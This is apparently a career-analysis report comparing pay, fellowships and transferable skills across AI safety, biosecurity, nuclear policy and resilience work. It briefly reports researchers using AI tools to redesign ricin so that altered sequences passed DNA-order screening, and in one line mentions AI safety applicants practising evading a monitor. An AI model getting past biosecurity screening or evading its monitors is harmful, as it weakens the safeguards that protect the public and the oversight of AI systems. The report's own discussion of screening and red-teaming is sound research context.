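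Technical skill doesn't explain all of Anthropic's lead in pay. In May, Anthropic (2026) advertised places for economics and policy fellows at $15,400 a month, 3.6 times what the Scoville fellowship pays. But some AI fellowships pay very little. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* offers $5,000 for five months of part-time work.

Foreign applicants may not be able to take the best-paid places. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for its fellows, while MATS helps those who need one.

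### Salaries after a fellowship

Advertised salaries differ even more than stipends, but the AI jobs require more experience. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, posted in March 2026, involves running experiments on how to understand and steer AI systems. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, posted the same month, is at a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. SecureBio's *Senior Research Associate* involves preparing and sequencing samples for its early-warning system.

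Two Washington organisations advertised nuclear jobs that are about half research and half administration: the Federation of American Scientists' *Research and Program Associate, Nuclear Information Project* and CSIS's *Program Coordinator and Research Assistant* (2026). The nearest equivalent for government work is BNBI's *Research Associate, Aerobiology* (2026), a post at a contractor-run federal biodefence laboratory.

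| Employer | Type | Advertised salary, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI company | $350,000–500,000, plus equity |
| METR | AI safety non-profit | $250,000–450,000 |
| SecureBio | Biosecurity non-profit | $90,000–100,000 |
| Federation of American Scientists | Nuclear policy | $62,000–68,000 |
| CSIS | Nuclear policy | $55,000–65,000 |
| BNBI | Government laboratory | About $56,000–93,000 |

The bottom of Anthropic's salary range is five times the top of the Federation of American Scientists' range, but these jobs are for people at different career stages. For its nuclear post, the federation asks for one to three years' experience, which can include internships. Anthropic wants significant engineering experience, and METR wants people who can manage other researchers and judge their work, so neither is offering a normal first job. Anthropic's fellowship may offer a quicker way in, since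 over 40 percent of earlier fellows received a full-time offer, though the company doesn't give the salaries offered.

Experience alone doesn't close the pay gap. In June 2026, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation advertised a mid-level job, *Senior Communications Associate*, at $55,000 to $60,000. In 2025, SecureBio offered $70,000 to $115,000 for a *Software Engineer, AI Safety and Biosecurity* to help assess AI models, and an AI company could want the same programmers.

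Some biosecurity employers pay well. Coefficient Giving offered about $135,000 to programme associates and $184,000 to senior ones in 2025, according to Effective Altruism New Zealand's *(Senior) Program Associate, Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness*. BlueDot Impact advertised a biosecurity post at $150,000 to $225,000 and described this as above normal non-profit pay. But laboratory work, which may suit more beginners, pays less. Active Site offers research associates $65,000 to $80,000.

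### Expected pay

A high salary is worth little to someone who is unlikely to get the job. A simple way to compare two routes is:

expected pay = *p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

Here *p* is the chance of getting a post in the field, *S* is the post's salary, and *F* is what the person could otherwise earn elsewhere with the experience they have gained.

Suppose someone has a one-in-eight chance of becoming an Anthropic fellow and then a 40 percent chance of a job offer. Their overall chance of a job is 5 percent, so a salary of $350,000 adds $17,500 to their expected pay. A 30 percent chance of a $95,000 biosecurity job adds $28,500. If the person would otherwise earn $40,000, their total expected pay is slightly higher with the biosecurity option, at $56,500 compared with $55,500.

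That lead disappears if experience in AI opens up better jobs elsewhere:

| Route | Chance of a post | Salary | Pay elsewhere | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | $350,000 | $40,000 | $55,500 |
| Biosecurity | 30% | $95,000 | $40,000 | $56,500 |
| AI, with a technology job to fall back on | 5% | $350,000 | $120,000 | $131,500 |
| Biosecurity, with the same technology job to fall back on | 30% | $95,000 | $120,000 | $112,500 |

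A biologist who learned machine learning while trying to enter AI safety, and could then get a $120,000 technology job, would expect to earn $75,000 more than on the biosecurity route. Nearly all of the difference comes from the technology job rather than the small chance of working at Anthropic.

An experienced programmer may be able to fall back on that technology job on either route. Expected pay is still higher on the AI route, but by $19,000. The biosecurity post pays this person $25,000 less than the technology job, so a better chance of getting it lowers their expected pay. SecureBio therefore has to attract programmers with something other than money.

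These probabilities are invented, and a small change can reverse the result. With a salary of $72,500, the middle of Active Site's range, the biosecurity route in the first comparison would come out $5,750 behind. The technology job is also less certain than it looks if AI agents reduce demand for junior programmers.

Searching for a job costs money too. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* models a software engineer who takes six months off to apply for jobs. In its example a failed attempt costs $25,000, which the engineer could have donated instead. The model treats each application as an independent chance, and the search breaks even when that chance is:

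*p*\* = (*c* × *d*) / (*n* × *g*)

In this formula, *c* is the yearly cost of searching, *n* is the number of applications per year, and *g* is the yearly gain from success, including the value the person puts on doing good. The discount rate *d* is roughly one divided by the number of years the gain matters. If *c* is $50,000, *n* is 24 and *g* is $100,000, each application needs a 0.2 percent chance of success if the gain matters for ten years, and 0.7 percent if it matters for three.

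Someone who expects AI to transform the world within three years has less reason to spend six months looking for a job, unless they also think each year of work is worth more. The article adds that career advisers rarely publish the data people need to estimate their own chances.

### When AI and other fields pay the same

The Horizon Fellowship, which places people in technology policy jobs, sets pay by seniority. For 2027 it offers $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows and at least $190,000 to senior fellows, according to the call for applications that Binghamton University reprinted. A fellow working on AI earns the same as an equally senior one working on biotechnology, so pay during the fellowship can't explain why someone who could do either would prefer AI.

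Expected later earnings could draw applicants to AI work, since someone who knows AI policy may have better-paid options outside government. Horizon tries to limit this effect. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon didn't want low pay to put people off, but also didn't want to attract people who would refuse a government salary later. A biosecurity charity that raised its pay to compete with AI companies would also risk attracting people who soon leave.

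The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, but did not say how many had each. Even a large majority in AI would not prove that people prefer it, because more applicants might have trained in computing, or more government offices might have asked for AI specialists.

In 2024, the Federation of American Scientists advertised a junior AI post, *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies Policy Associate*, at $60,000 to $70,000, almost the same as its nuclear post two years later. The large differences in pay therefore come partly from the kind of employer. Someone who chooses AI policy at a think tank gives up most of the AI industry's pay advantage, at least at first.

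### Attention, advice and student groups

Prestige could attract people to AI even where the pay is the same. In an online discussion, someone who wanted more people to work on biological risks suspected that AI had drawn too many people because of its higher status and career benefits. They added that social influences, better pay and the excitement of a fast-moving technology had affected their own choices. This is one person's account, but few people admit to such motives in public.

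AI fellowships also get publicity that other programmes would struggle to match. Built In, a website about technology jobs, put Anthropic's weekly stipend in a headline. Scoville's $990 a week is unlikely to make headlines, so a student who doesn't already follow nuclear policy may never hear of the fellowship.

Career advice has also shifted towards AI. In March 2025, the charity 80,000 Hours announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It would still list other jobs on its job board but set a higher bar for them, and would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. The charity accepted that this would leave those areas more neglected, and suggested that someone else could start an organisation for biosecurity or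 nuclear careers.

Biosecurity lost less of this support than nuclear policy, because 80,000 Hours still planned to cover biological risks that AI makes worse. The change was also smaller than it sounds, because the charity had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 and its advisers already gave priority to people interested in it. Applications to GovAI nearly doubled in 2025, but the new strategy may not have been the cause, since public interest in AI was growing anyway.

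Student groups introduce people to AI safety before they choose a career. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* describes the AI safety groups at Oxford, Harvard and MIT as a possible model for biosecurity, whose community is geared towards people in mid-career or later. A ZipRecruiter listing offers $100,000 to $150,000 a year to lead workshops for the Harvard and MIT groups, at least as much as SecureBio pays a senior research associate with four years of laboratory experience. Speakers at the spring 2026 workshops included people from Anthropic, METR and Google DeepMind, so students could meet possible employers without applying for anything.

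### Caution about hazardous information

An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm, such as a description of how to make a pathogen more dangerous. People in biosecurity worry that publicising the worst threats could give attackers ideas. Some people in online discussions have blamed this caution for the lack of good routes into work on the worst biological risks.

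Caution about sharing dangerous information could slow recruitment in biosecurity. An AI safety researcher can publish a list of open problems and invite students to try them, but a biosecurity researcher may have to keep the most alarming problems private and meet newcomers before deciding how much to tell them. These meetings take up the time of a small number of experts, and the secrecy makes it harder to convince outsiders that the danger is real.

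In *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding*, Abbey exempts most defensive work from this caution, but others may draw the line elsewhere. Experts interviewed for 80,000 Hours' *What are experts in biosecurity worried about?* disagreed about how openly the field should share sensitive information, and some argued that more openness would help solve problems.

Secrecy can't be the whole explanation. Instructions for home-made air filters are not very sensitive, yet Snyder-Beattie knew of nobody working full-time on them in 2025. A general reluctance to publicise biological risks might have kept people away from that work too, but so might a lack of employers, money or interest. If caution was the main obstacle, openly advertised programmes such as Pivotal's should now attract plenty of good applicants. Slower recruitment may have been justified if it kept dangerous ideas from spreading.

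### Evidence about why people choose AI

The pay gap is well documented, but there is very little evidence that it leads people to choose AI over other fields. *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk often or sometimes feel* reports an August 2024 survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand, of whom 17 worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to. Respondents rated a shortage of well-paid local jobs as the biggest barrier (3.11 out of 5), followed by a lack of mentorship (3.03).

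The survey shows that pay matters to people who want to work in AI safety. But the respondents had chosen the field even though well-paid jobs were scarce where they lived, so high salaries may not have attracted them to begin with. The survey had no question about whether they had considered biosecurity or nuclear policy, and it could not include anyone who had chosen those fields instead.

MATS's alumni survey has a similar limit. Only 30 percent of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. Money probably makes a fellowship possible for many people, but they might have needed just as much money to spend ten weeks on biosecurity.

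Individual cases don't settle the matter either. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* was moving into the field after more than 20 years in public health, although several people had told them that former government employees were too rigid for it. The commenter doesn't explain what made the move worthwhile.

MATS could collect better evidence with a short survey of applicants. Its autumn 2026 application offered AI and biosecurity tracks with the same stipend, housing and meals, and let people apply to more than one. MATS could ask those who applied to both which they would choose if they got into both, why, and whether they would switch if the other track paid $1,000 a month more. If most would switch, higher stipends might bring more people into biosecurity. If few would, funders could do more by creating jobs for fellows to move into.

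## Which junior skills carry over to biosecurity, nuclear and resilience roles

Many applicants rejected by AI safety fellowships already have skills that biosecurity organisations need, such as testing AI models or writing software that processes a lot of data. Most of them still couldn't get the advertised jobs, usually because they have too little work experience rather than too little knowledge of biology. Nuclear policy and resilience organisations use fewer of these skills and have less money for hiring.

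### Machine learning

A junior AI safety researcher's skills carry over most directly to testing AI models on biology. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told 80,000 Hours that virologists scored 22 percent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's best model in early 2025 scored about 45 percent. Only virologists could have written those questions, but a programmer can run them on each new model and find out why a score looks wrong.

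For this kind of work in 2025, SecureBio wanted one to two years of professional software experience and preferred, but did not require, a life sciences background. Its engineers use Inspect, an open-source framework for testing AI models, which some applicants will know from AI safety projects. In a 2026 listing for a *Senior Software Engineer, AI Benchmarking*, SecureBio asked for at least five years' experience and did not ask for biology. That post is more senior, so the two listings don't show that requirements for junior applicants have risen.

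Testing specialised biological models, such as those that design proteins, takes more preparation. The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, required hands-on work with such models and enough biology to judge whether their output made sense for its *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* post, which closed to applicants in September 2026. The listing set no minimum years of experience. Someone who has only trained language models would probably first need to do a long research project on biological ones, perhaps a master's thesis or part of a doctorate.

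Another use for these skills is screening DNA orders. According to Moulange, researchers at Microsoft used AI tools to redesign the toxin ricin and got the altered sequences past DNA manufacturers' screening. They did not make the toxin, but other software predicted that many of the designs would work. Screening sequences by what they do might catch such changes. MATS's *Gary Abel* lists projects on this for fellows at Fourth Eon Biosecurity, including studying the inner workings of protein models. A fellow who has studied language models this way would know many of the methods but would have to learn how a protein's sequence relates to its function.

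SecureBio's early-warning system has a project for machine-learning people too. It sequences the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs, which produces about 50 billion pairs of short DNA readings a week. In MATS's *Evan Fields*, the mentor proposes using a genomic language model, which predicts DNA much as a chatbot's model predicts words, to flag sequences that surprise it. A standard measure of surprise is:

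perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

*N* is the number of DNA letters in the sequence, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual letter at position *i*. DNA has four letters, so a model that has learned nothing gives each a probability of one quarter, and its perplexity is 4. A model that gives every correct letter a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. An unusually high perplexity suggests that the sequence is unlike anything in the training data.

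A machine-learning graduate could write this calculation in an afternoon, but interpreting the results is much harder. If the system wrongly flagged one pair of readings in a million, it would raise 50,000 false alarms a week, and somebody would have to know which were sequencing errors or harmless microbes. At an invented price of $1 per million pairs, running the model on everything would cost $50,000 a week.

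Fields considers experience with sequencing or public health useful but not essential. Another biosecurity mentor asks only for an interest in the subject and either programming or statistics (MATS, *Oliver Crook*). MATS's biosecurity projects last ten to twelve weeks. A capable programmer probably needs about that long to learn enough biology for a first project, and would need much longer to learn to run a laboratory.

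### Software and data engineering

Engineers can move into disease detection with even less biology. SecureBio's 50 billion pairs a week come to about 83,000 a second, and Kaufman, who leads the detection team, expects the total to more than double within a year. He also wants to cut processing time from about twelve hours to two. An engineer could have learned to solve these speed and reliability problems at a bank or a video-streaming company.

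The two jobs Kaufman posted in 2026 require no biology, but neither is suitable for a new graduate. An earlier listing, SecureBio's *Bioinformatics Engineer*, is closer to entry level. It requires at least two years of professional experience, plus expertise in three of nine areas. Seven of the nine, including cloud computing and data analysis, involve no biology, so a strong programmer could qualify without knowing any biology and learn it on the job. AI agents may take over some of the routine programming before today's graduates have two years of experience.

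### Policy writing and operations

A policy writer could start with threat modelling, which means working out who might cause harm, how, and what would stop them. For this work, MATS's *SecureBio AI* seeks sceptical people who reason clearly and write well. One possible project is to study how quickly dangerous biological abilities will spread as AI models become cheaper to run. Someone who has written about AI regulation could begin soon, but would need to read about past biological weapons programmes and learn what tests of AI models can and can't measure.

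Regulatory work is a slower route, because few people could do it well after a summer of reading. One expert interviewed by Franz and Alexanian suggested learning how regulators approve diagnostic tests, since tests that look for many pathogens at once need a path to approval.

Operations skills carry over most easily, because payroll and office leases work the same way in any field. Junior operations roles include the Operations Associate at Blueprint Biosecurity and the coordinator at the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. A newcomer would mainly need to learn how the organisation handles sensitive information, which probably takes weeks. *If you’re agentic, work in biosecurity* also asks for chiefs of staff, founders, and people from logistics to work on mask stockpiles, but those skills usually come from years of management experience.

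### Whether biosecurity needs more biologists

Bakerlee calls it a common misconception that good biosecurity work requires a background in biology, and thinks projects lack someone to take responsibility for them more often than they lack technical expertise.

Several employers insist on specialists. SecureBio's *Metagenomics Scientist* role required extensive practical work in sequencing, plus either a doctorate and two years' applied experience or a master's degree and five years. A machine-learning graduate who started now would need about seven years to qualify. *Member of Technical Staff, Virology*, a job building tests for AI models, requires a doctorate in virology or a closely related field and substantial laboratory experience. Anthropic's *Biological Safety Research Scientist* posting lists a doctorate in a subject such as virology or computational biology as its first requirement.

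| Job | Biology | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, data pipelines (2026) | None | About level 4–5 at Google |
| SecureBio, cloud systems (2026) | None | About level 5–6 at Google |
| SecureBio, bioinformatics | Optional for a very strong programmer | At least 2 years |
| SecureBio, AI evaluations (2025) | Preferred | 1–2 years |
| SecureBio, AI benchmarking (2026) | None listed | At least 5 years |
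| AI Security Institute, biological models (2026) | Required | Hands-on work with biological models |
| SecureBio, metagenomics | Graduate degree | 2 years after a doctorate or 5 after a master's |
| Virology benchmarks (2026) | Doctorate | Substantial laboratory work |

Bakerlee is mostly describing project leaders, so these jobs don't refute the claim. A leader who knows no biology can hire a virologist, but only if there is one willing to join. So the field could be short of leaders and still have some posts that only a biologist can fill. Bakerlee's claim holds up well for programmers, since none of SecureBio's five computing jobs requires biology training, though all five call for professional experience.

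Inexperience is less of an obstacle in biosecurity as a whole than at SecureBio. The 80,000 Hours job board listed 287 biosecurity roles in 2025, of which 44 were open to entry-level applicants and another 100 to people with one to four years' experience, so about half were open to someone fairly junior.

A young job seeker answered that many junior listings were part-time projects or expressions of interest, and that others were also open to senior candidates or required an advanced degree. They doubted that someone without a doctorate could compete for more than five to ten of the entry-level roles open at the time. Nobody seems to have checked who got the jobs. If people with eight years' experience are taking posts meant for people with two, a graduate's chances are worse than you would expect from the number of junior listings.

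### National security experience and other barriers

Moulange most wants to hear from people with deep national security experience, especially those who have worked with intelligence agencies. He says the field also needs a "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways to break a system. An AI safety applicant who has tried to evade a monitor has practised this habit, but a course can't replace years of work inside an intelligence agency or the contacts that come with it.

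He argues that more junior people who know the subject very well can make a large difference, although AI companies often look for people with decades of experience. He supports ERA's AIxBio fellowship, so he has some interest in encouraging junior people.

Security clearance can also be a barrier, regardless of an applicant's ability. The AI Security Institute's post requires one clearance that normally depends on five years' residence in Britain and a higher one that typically requires around ten. Someone who moved there for a one-year master's degree might have to wait another four years for the first and about nine for the second. The institute sponsors candidates through the process and may be able to hire people of any nationality, so where an applicant has lived could matter more than their nationality.

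One of Franz and Alexanian's experts recommended defence work on biological threats, particularly for American and British citizens but also for citizens of a few other countries, such as Germany and Sweden. Citizens of most other countries would need to find other kinds of work.

SecureBio sponsors visas for its *Genomic Biosecurity Scientist* position but not for its bioinformatics and metagenomics jobs. According to SecureBio's *Work with us*, most roles are in person in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the organization may consider sponsorship if needed. Its AI evaluation jobs have been remote, which makes them more realistic for a programmer in Nairobi, for example, although the 2025 position paid less in most places outside the United States.

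### Nuclear policy and resilience work

Writing and research skills carry over to nuclear policy better than machine learning does. Someone who has written policy briefs and organised events could do much of the work in the junior posts at the Federation of American Scientists and CSIS. They would still have to learn how deterrence works, the terms of the treaties and how countries make weapons material. The federation asks for one to three years' experience, which gives some idea of how long that takes.

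A data engineer might help estimate China's stock of weapons material by combining satellite images with trade records. The engineer would need to work with a nuclear specialist, because an error could come from misunderstanding a reactor rather than from the code. Carnegie's programme to teach nuclear and AI specialists about each other's fields suggests that few people know both. Government jobs would use more technical skills, but many require citizenship and a clearance.

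Statistics and programming are useful in resilience work, for example in modelling harvests when sunlight is reduced. A graduate would first need to learn which crops tolerate cold and low light, and where existing models fail. Studying this in a university department for a year or two would be more practical than applying to ALLFED, which has had to cut its team. ALLFED takes volunteers, and four of them have since found paid work in biosecurity, but without the total number of volunteers we can't tell how often volunteering leads to a job.

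### What happens to fellows who cross over

There is hardly any evidence about how AIxBio fellows fare in the job market. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* reports more than 200 fellows across all its programmes and names 27 who now work on risks from advanced AI. None of them is listed at a biosecurity organisation, but the list was not meant to cover that field. ERA's first AIxBio round ended in March 2026, so even complete records would cover less than a year of later work.

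Horizon's high placement rate combines biotechnology with AI and other technologies, so it doesn't show whether anyone went from machine learning into biosecurity.

A few careers show that people can move into biosecurity from other fields. Fields has a doctorate in operations research and was a vice-president at a transport start-up before joining SecureBio. Moulange used machine learning to study breast cancer for his doctorate. He then joined a GovAI fellowship in 2023 as its only fellow working on biology, and worked as a contractor before his current job. According to MATS's *Aman Patel, Adin Richards*, Patel has a bachelor's degree in computational neuroscience and led special projects at Blueprint Biosecurity before becoming a grantmaker. Of the three, only Fields had no background in biology, and he was already senior when he moved.

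Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that their team tripled in 2025 and added people in machine learning, software, virology and policy. They don't give the new staff's previous jobs, so it is unclear whether any came from AI safety or had been rejected by its fellowships.

### One graduate and three options

Suppose someone has a recent master's degree in machine learning, one unfinished project on monitoring AI systems, no background in biology and no full-time work experience. Three AI safety fellowships have rejected them, and they are considering an AIxBio programme, a detection job at SecureBio and a nuclear policy fellowship.

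The rejections are some evidence about the graduate's chances elsewhere. Suppose that before applying, they were equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 30 percent chance at each fellowship, or a weak one, with a 1 percent chance. A strong candidate would be rejected three times in a row with probability 0.7³, or 34 percent, and a weak one with probability 0.99³, or 97 percent. After three rejections, the chance that the graduate is strong is 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.97), or 26 percent, and their chance at a fourth, similar fellowship has fallen from 15.5 to about 9 percent. If a mentor had ranked them before one of the rejections, these estimates should be higher.

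An AIxBio programme is the best of the three options to try now. ERA accepts people whose experience is in machine learning, and some MATS mentors require little beyond that. The graduate could first try a hackathon like the *AI x Bio Hackathon* run by BlueDot Impact, Apart Research and Cambridge Biosecurity Hub. That event required no biosecurity experience, and its prizes included a faster route into the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's fellowship.

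The graduate does not yet qualify for the detection job. Two years at an ordinary company, working on systems that handle large amounts of data, would bring them up to the minimum for the bioinformatics post. They could learn to analyse public sequencing data in their spare time.

The nuclear fellowship suits only applicants who want a career writing about nuclear weapons. The Scoville fellowship is the most realistic choice for a new graduate, but it has few places, and an unfinished machine-learning project would add little to an application.

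Invented odds can help compare the first two routes. If the graduate had a 10 percent chance of an AIxBio fellowship place and then a 25 percent chance of a biosecurity job, the fellowship route would succeed 2.5 percent of the time. If two years of engineering gave the graduate a 20 percent chance of a biosecurity job, trying the fellowship first and engineering second would succeed about 22 percent of the time. The fellowship alone would match engineering alone if the chances of a place and then a job were 50 and 40 percent.

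The graduate can apply to AIxBio programmes while looking for an engineering job. If a programme accepts them after they have started work, they will have to decide whether ten weeks of research is worth giving up a salary and the experience SecureBio asks for. Someone who expects AI to make pandemics much easier to engineer within two years has more reason to accept the place.
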